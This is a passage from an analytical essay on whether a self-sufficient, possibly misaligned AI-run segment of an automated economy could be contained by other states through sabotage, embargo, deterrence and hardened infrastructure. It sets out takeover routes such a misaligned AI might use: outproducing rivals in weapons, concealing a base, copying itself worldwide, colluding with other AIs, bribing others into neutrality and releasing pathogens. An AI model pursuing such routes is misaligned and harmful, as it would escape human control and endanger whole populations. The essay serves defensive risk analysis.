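Faster growth matters for security because armies depend on industry. Binder expects an automated economy could outproduce an unautomated rival in every kind of weapon, from artillery shells to drones, and would need ever fewer soldiers to use them. A state with few people could then field more firepower than a much more populous one. In an economy that doubles yearly, a two-year head start means four times the production.

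In the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether twice a rival's output could amount to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. This is presumably because economies have recently taken about 30 years to double. The comparison is loose, because a country that makes twice as many of today's missiles as its rival does not have the missiles of 30 years from now.

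A fragment could also be dangerous without reaching half of world output. The world spends about 2.5% of its output on armed forces, so a fragment with 5% could match that by spending half its output on weapons. It would then grow more slowly, and it would face arsenals that other states had built over decades. Those states could also spend far more than they do now. At the height of the Second World War, the United States devoted roughly 40% of its output to the war. If the rest of the world did the same, it would spend about fifteen times as much as the fragment.

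The rest of the world would also have an early advantage, because the first stage of Forethought's industrial explosion is human labour directed by AI, and nearly all humans would be outside the fragment. Forethought guesses that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from better workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from people moving out of office jobs. These factors come mainly from comparing the best workers and firms with average ones, so they may overstate the gain, since some of the best firms just have better equipment or products. But even a threefold increase would matter a great deal in a race that takes four or five years. To achieve it, people outside the fragment would need AI they could trust to direct their factories.

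### Breaking the loop

States might attack the fragment before it could build many weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states deter one another from building dangerous AI by threatening to disable each other's projects, an arrangement it calls mutual assured AI malfunction. The methods escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres or their power plants. The proposal concerns AI projects that still depend on the surrounding economy, but states could use the same methods against a self-sufficient fragment.

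A closed loop near the minimum size would be a particularly easy target because it has only one plant for each process. Losing any plant breaks the loop, and an embargo stops the fragment from buying a replacement. Suppose there are 100 essential processes and each plant independently has a 5% chance of being destroyed. With one plant per process, the chance that every process survives is 0.6%. With two plants per process it is 78%, and with three it is 99%. A fragment that expects an attack therefore needs to be two or three times the minimum size, or to have large stocks and the ability to rebuild quickly.

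Real attackers would choose their targets, which makes duplication less effective, but they often choose badly. In 1943 American bombers attacked the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt because so much German machinery depended on them. Germany used its stocks, redesigned some machines, moved production and imported bearings from Sweden. Attacks on its synthetic fuel plants in 1944 did far more harm, cutting production of aviation fuel by more than 90% within months. A factory whose products wear out slowly can be a poor target, even if no machine can be made without them. Destroying a fragment's chip factory might have little effect for years, whereas destroying its power supply would stop its computers almost at once unless it had batteries or generators.

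Outsiders could also refuse the fragment land and minerals. This would do little harm to a fragment that only maintained itself, but a growing one would need more space. If solar farms produce an average of 10 watts per square metre, an AI that starts with one gigawatt of solar power needs 100 square kilometres of land. After its power supply doubles ten times, it needs about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. It would have to buy this land from its neighbours, take it by force, build at sea or use a more compact source of power.

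Space would offer a way round this limit, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Forethought suggests that a country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by claiming the solar system's resources. But it is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of those resources, since others could also build rockets or try to stop the launches.

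Force is less useful against an AI that has copied itself onto computers around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the American research institute RAND, examined three last resorts against such an AI: an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the ground, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI built to hunt it down. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found none of them reliable, and some could provoke nuclear retaliation. A fragment with its own factories has a more definite location, which makes ordinary attacks easier. But the fragment could disconnect from the internet and carry on, so a shutdown would mainly hurt everyone else.

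### Shelter, delay and concealment

A nuclear-armed state could protect the self-sufficient part from foreign attack. It might do so because it did not believe the AI was misaligned, or because it hoped the AI would make it dominant. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) predicts that superpowers will race for AI that could give them an overwhelming advantage, unless they can jointly prevent its development. A government might therefore be very reluctant to destroy an AI it thought it controlled. Other states would then have to rely on sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes, which would risk nuclear war.

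*Against racing to AGI* also predicts that AI development will eventually no longer need large data centres, as software and hardware improve and developers learn to spread training over many sites. Attackers would then have fewer obvious targets. This would protect an AI's software more than its industry, because a steelworks cannot be divided among many small sites.

Deterrence also needs a clear red line, so that other states can tell when one has crossed it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the state making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out, and that even historical examples of sabotage come mostly from wartime. A closed loop has no obvious red line, because each factory that helps to complete it can pass for ordinary vertical integration and would hardly seem to justify a missile strike. If other states wait until the loop is complete, they may have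 to attack a self-sufficient part that can already defend itself.

Delay by the rest of the world would help the fragment in the growth race. If the others take a year to recognise the threat, a year to agree and another year to begin growing as fast as the fragment, its share settles at 28%. RAND has tested how officials might respond to a more sudden threat, a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the exercise, in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to work out what the attack meant for national security before recommending a response. Officials would have more time to respond to a gradual industrial build-up than to a cyberattack, but they would have less reason to meet.

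A hidden base would be harder to attack, but it would be difficult to keep hidden while it grew rapidly. Factories and data centres give off heat, and mines leave large pits and waste heaps. Dispersing them makes each site harder to notice but adds traffic between sites, which outsiders can observe and interrupt. An AI could perhaps hide an old stock of chips and a small workshop for years, but it could hardly hide an industry that doubled every year until it rivalled the rest of the world.

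### What division can still do

Division may therefore help even after one fragment has become self-sufficient, because the other fragments can resist it. In the earlier example of ten equal fragments that could each stand alone, the chance that at least one was misaligned and self-sufficient was 40%, but the chance that misaligned AIs controlled at least half the economy was only about 1 in 16,000. In an undivided economy, there would be a 5% chance that the single AI was misaligned, and nobody outside would have the industry to resist it.

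These figures again assume that the AIs fail independently and that the sound fragments act together. If half of each fragment's risk comes from a flaw that all ten share, the chance that misaligned AIs control at least half rises to about 2.5%. Collusion between AIs with different goals would raise it further. The sound fragments are also far from certain to act, because each would prefer to let the others spend the resources and risk retaliation. The misaligned AI could offer some of them cheap robots in return for staying neutral.

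The best division for resistance differs from the best one for preserving dependence. Losing one supplier could cripple a group of specialised fragments. Fragments that can each make their own power, weapons and chips are better able to fight, but also better able to break away. Very small fragments would be poor at both unless a government could organise them quickly.

The other fragments could prepare by making their infrastructure harder to attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a RAND paper's optimistic view of designing practical safeguards against attacks by a superintelligent AI. Hardening would also help against people who used an obedient AI to seize power. It would be useful however many misaligned fragments there were, and nobody would need to identify them in advance.

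Biological weapons are a more serious problem for the argument that nine fragments can contain one. A self-sufficient AI does not have to outproduce people to kill them, and its robots cannot catch a disease. Borders between firms or countries would offer little protection against a pathogen that spread before anyone noticed it. The other fragments might still deter an AI that wanted to survive if they had automated forces that would destroy its factories even after their human commanders had died, but people would have to trust those forces not to start a war themselves.
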